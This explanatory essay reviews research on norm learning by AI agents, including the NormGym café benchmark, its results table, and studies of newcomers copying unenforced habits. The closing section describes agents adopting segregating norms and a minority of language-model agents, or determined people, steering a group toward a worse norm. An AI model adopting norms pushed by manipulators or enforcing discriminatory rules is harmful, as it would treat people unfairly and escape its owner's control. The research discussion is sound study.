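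Pepper stores each permission as an uncertainty interval like the ones for talking in a library. A single "yes" sets the interval to [1, 1], which means complete certainty. A later "no" widens it, for example to [0.5, 1]. Pepper therefore reacts much faster than the waiter robot that has watched 100 trips, but the interval doesn't show whether the rule has changed, the second library has a different rule, or the two people disagree.

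### Language models as newcomers

Language models can state a norm in words and revise the wording as evidence comes in. *Social Contract AI* (Fränken, Kwok and colleagues, 2023), an early test of this, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide something and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. GPT-4 played the roles of a group of users, who were all selfish, all altruistic or all fair, and an assistant that had to work out the group's policy. After each round of ten games, another copy of the model read the results and rewrote the assistant's instructions.

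After one revision, the assistant's offers were close to the users'. In a group that was 80% selfish and 20% altruistic, about 80% of the simulations ended with a selfish assistant and 20% with an altruistic one. In each run, the assistant settled on one policy instead of recording that the group had two.

The researchers then asked an assistant that had learned to divide dollars selfishly to divide medicine. Its offers depended heavily on its starting disposition, which they had arbitrarily set to altruistic. In a variant that asked for reasons, the assistant gave away 22 of 33 litres of baby formula, saying infants need it. Fränken and colleagues count this as a failure to generalise, since the users' policy was simply to be selfish. But people who bargain hard over money might well share baby formula, and the assistant can't tell from games about dollars whether its users would. The users'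 policy also stayed fixed in every simulation, so the assistant never had to unlearn anything.

Newer experiments use arbitrary norms, so that a model can't succeed by recalling manners from its training data. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a newcomer joins two agents who discuss difficult exam questions. The pair share their reasoning only with agents that follow a hidden rule, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because", and otherwise reply "No response." The experiments covered 48 such rules. Newcomers that could consult a record of the last ten debates rarely followed the rule, even when they ran on a leading model. Adding a component dedicated to finding the norm helped considerably, although success varied a lot with the model and the type of rule.

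When the established agents also had habits that nobody enforced, the newcomers copied both the habits and the rule. The newcomers that followed the rule best also copied the habits most, and they continued even when the researchers penalised needless copying. Components that attended to sanctions reduced this copying but didn't eliminate it. The newcomer in the orchard example made the same mistake of treating a regularity in behaviour as a norm.

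### Fifty arbitrary norms

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed test of this ability. In this benchmark, a newcomer spends 200 steps in a simulated café with other agents, all subject to the same hidden norm. It must reach a place such as the counter or a chair and then leave. Any agent that breaks the norm gets a red X for one step. The newcomer loses 20 points for each of its own violations, as much as it earns for completing both parts of the task.

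The 50 norms belong to four families:

- Access (12 norms) covers where agents may go, for example that everybody must leave through the left door.
- Procedure (11 norms) covers how or when they may move, for example only on even-numbered turns.
- Coordination (16 norms) covers the shape of the queue at the counter, such as a zigzag.
- Allocation (11 norms) covers who gets what, for example that at most two agents may be in a marked zone.

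One of the other agents ignores the norm, so the newcomer can see that agent get sanctioned. After the 200 steps, the researchers freeze the newcomer's written belief about the norm and test it in six new episodes, three in the café and three in another building such as a library or pharmacy. The shortest route always breaks the norm, so no agent can pass by luck. The table shows how often each agent completed its task without a violation.

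| Agent | Café | New building |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Four smaller open models | 0% to 3.3% | 0% to 4.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, better of two versions | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88% | 88% |

Opus 5 completed 95.7% of the café tasks if norm violations are ignored, so the tasks themselves weren't the obstacle. The human figure covers half of the norms and counts only the best of about four people per norm, so it shows that people can learn these norms but not how well they usually do.

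A norm that a model had learned in the café mostly carried over to new environments. Opus 5 succeeded in 83 of 150 episodes in the café and 77 of 150 elsewhere, a difference that could easily be chance. This is encouraging, and it is consistent with the argument for explicit rules over rewards, since "leave through the left door" means the same thing in a pharmacy as in a café. The reinforcement learners did much worse in new buildings, but partly because they couldn't find their way around. In the café, the penalties made them so cautious that they spent about 55% of their steps waiting.

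The models' beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after compliant behaviour. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that it must stay more than six squares away from agents of other social groups. It saw other agents make 173 moves that contradicted this belief without being penalised, but revised the belief only after it was penalised itself. Most human participants reported relying either mainly on watching others or on both watching others and their own violations.

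The set-up may explain part of this difference. A model's memory held the last ten steps and up to five earlier steps with sanctions, so only about 30 of those 173 moves would have been in memory at once. The prompt also appears to have described the newcomer's own sanctions in words, while other agents' sanctions appeared only as marks in the picture. Testing the models with a written tally of everyone's moves and sanctions would show how much of the problem is due to memory rather than reasoning.

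The models' final beliefs also contained many false rules. For Opus 5, 43% of the rules it stated had no basis in the real norm, and another 29% just repeated its instructions. However, Li and colleagues found less careless copying than Wynn and colleagues did. They gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move, and GPT-5.6 Sol still succeeded every time on six of eight norms. But they had chosen norms on which it already had a perfect score, so the test is weak evidence of how it would do on harder ones.

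Training helped only a little. The researchers trained a small model on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Training it both to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' actions worked best, raising the success rate from 0% to 13.7%. Even then, the model barely revised its beliefs after seeing what happened to other agents.

The norms in NormGym never change during a run, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly for about 50 steps and then levelled off, even though the models kept breaking norms and receiving sanctions. They would probably not notice a norm that changed at step 100. Researchers could test this by switching the norm halfway through a run and comparing models that had just arrived with models that had already learned the old norm.

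### Picking up bad norms

An agent that adopts whatever norms a community enforces will adopt the bad ones too. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that real norms can preserve inefficient economic systems or discriminate against groups of people. Seven of NormGym's 50 norms depend on an agent's social group, marked by the colour of its shirt. Some of them assign each group its own door or seating area, and another forbids members of different groups from being in the same zone at once. The norms are deliberately arbitrary and the groups are fictional, but an agent still gets full marks for following the norms that segregate them.

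A norm can also become established without anyone wanting it. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three learners together in an orchard with no norms, the learners gradually converged on some, including the ban on moving while facing east, apparently in 6 of 13 runs. Each agent tried out possible norms, and the others took these trials as evidence because they assumed that everyone else knew the rules. A fleet of robots could make the same mistake on a larger scale. If five robots copy one error, a sixth that treats their behavior as independent evidence will become very confident that the error is correct.

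People could also exploit this openness. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) cites work by Ashery and colleagues (2025) in which a minority of language-model agents changed the group's prevailing norm. If a robot can learn within days that waiters no longer keep clear of idle guests, a few determined people can teach it a worse norm just as quickly.

Requiring more evidence before every update would slow such people down, but it would slow legitimate changes just as much. It would be better to separate learning a norm from adopting it. A robot needs to know that a club seats guests by social group to predict what people there will do, but it doesn't have to enforce the rule. Its owner could let it pick up new customs about drinks and queues by watching, but require a person's approval for any rule that treats people differently because of who they are.
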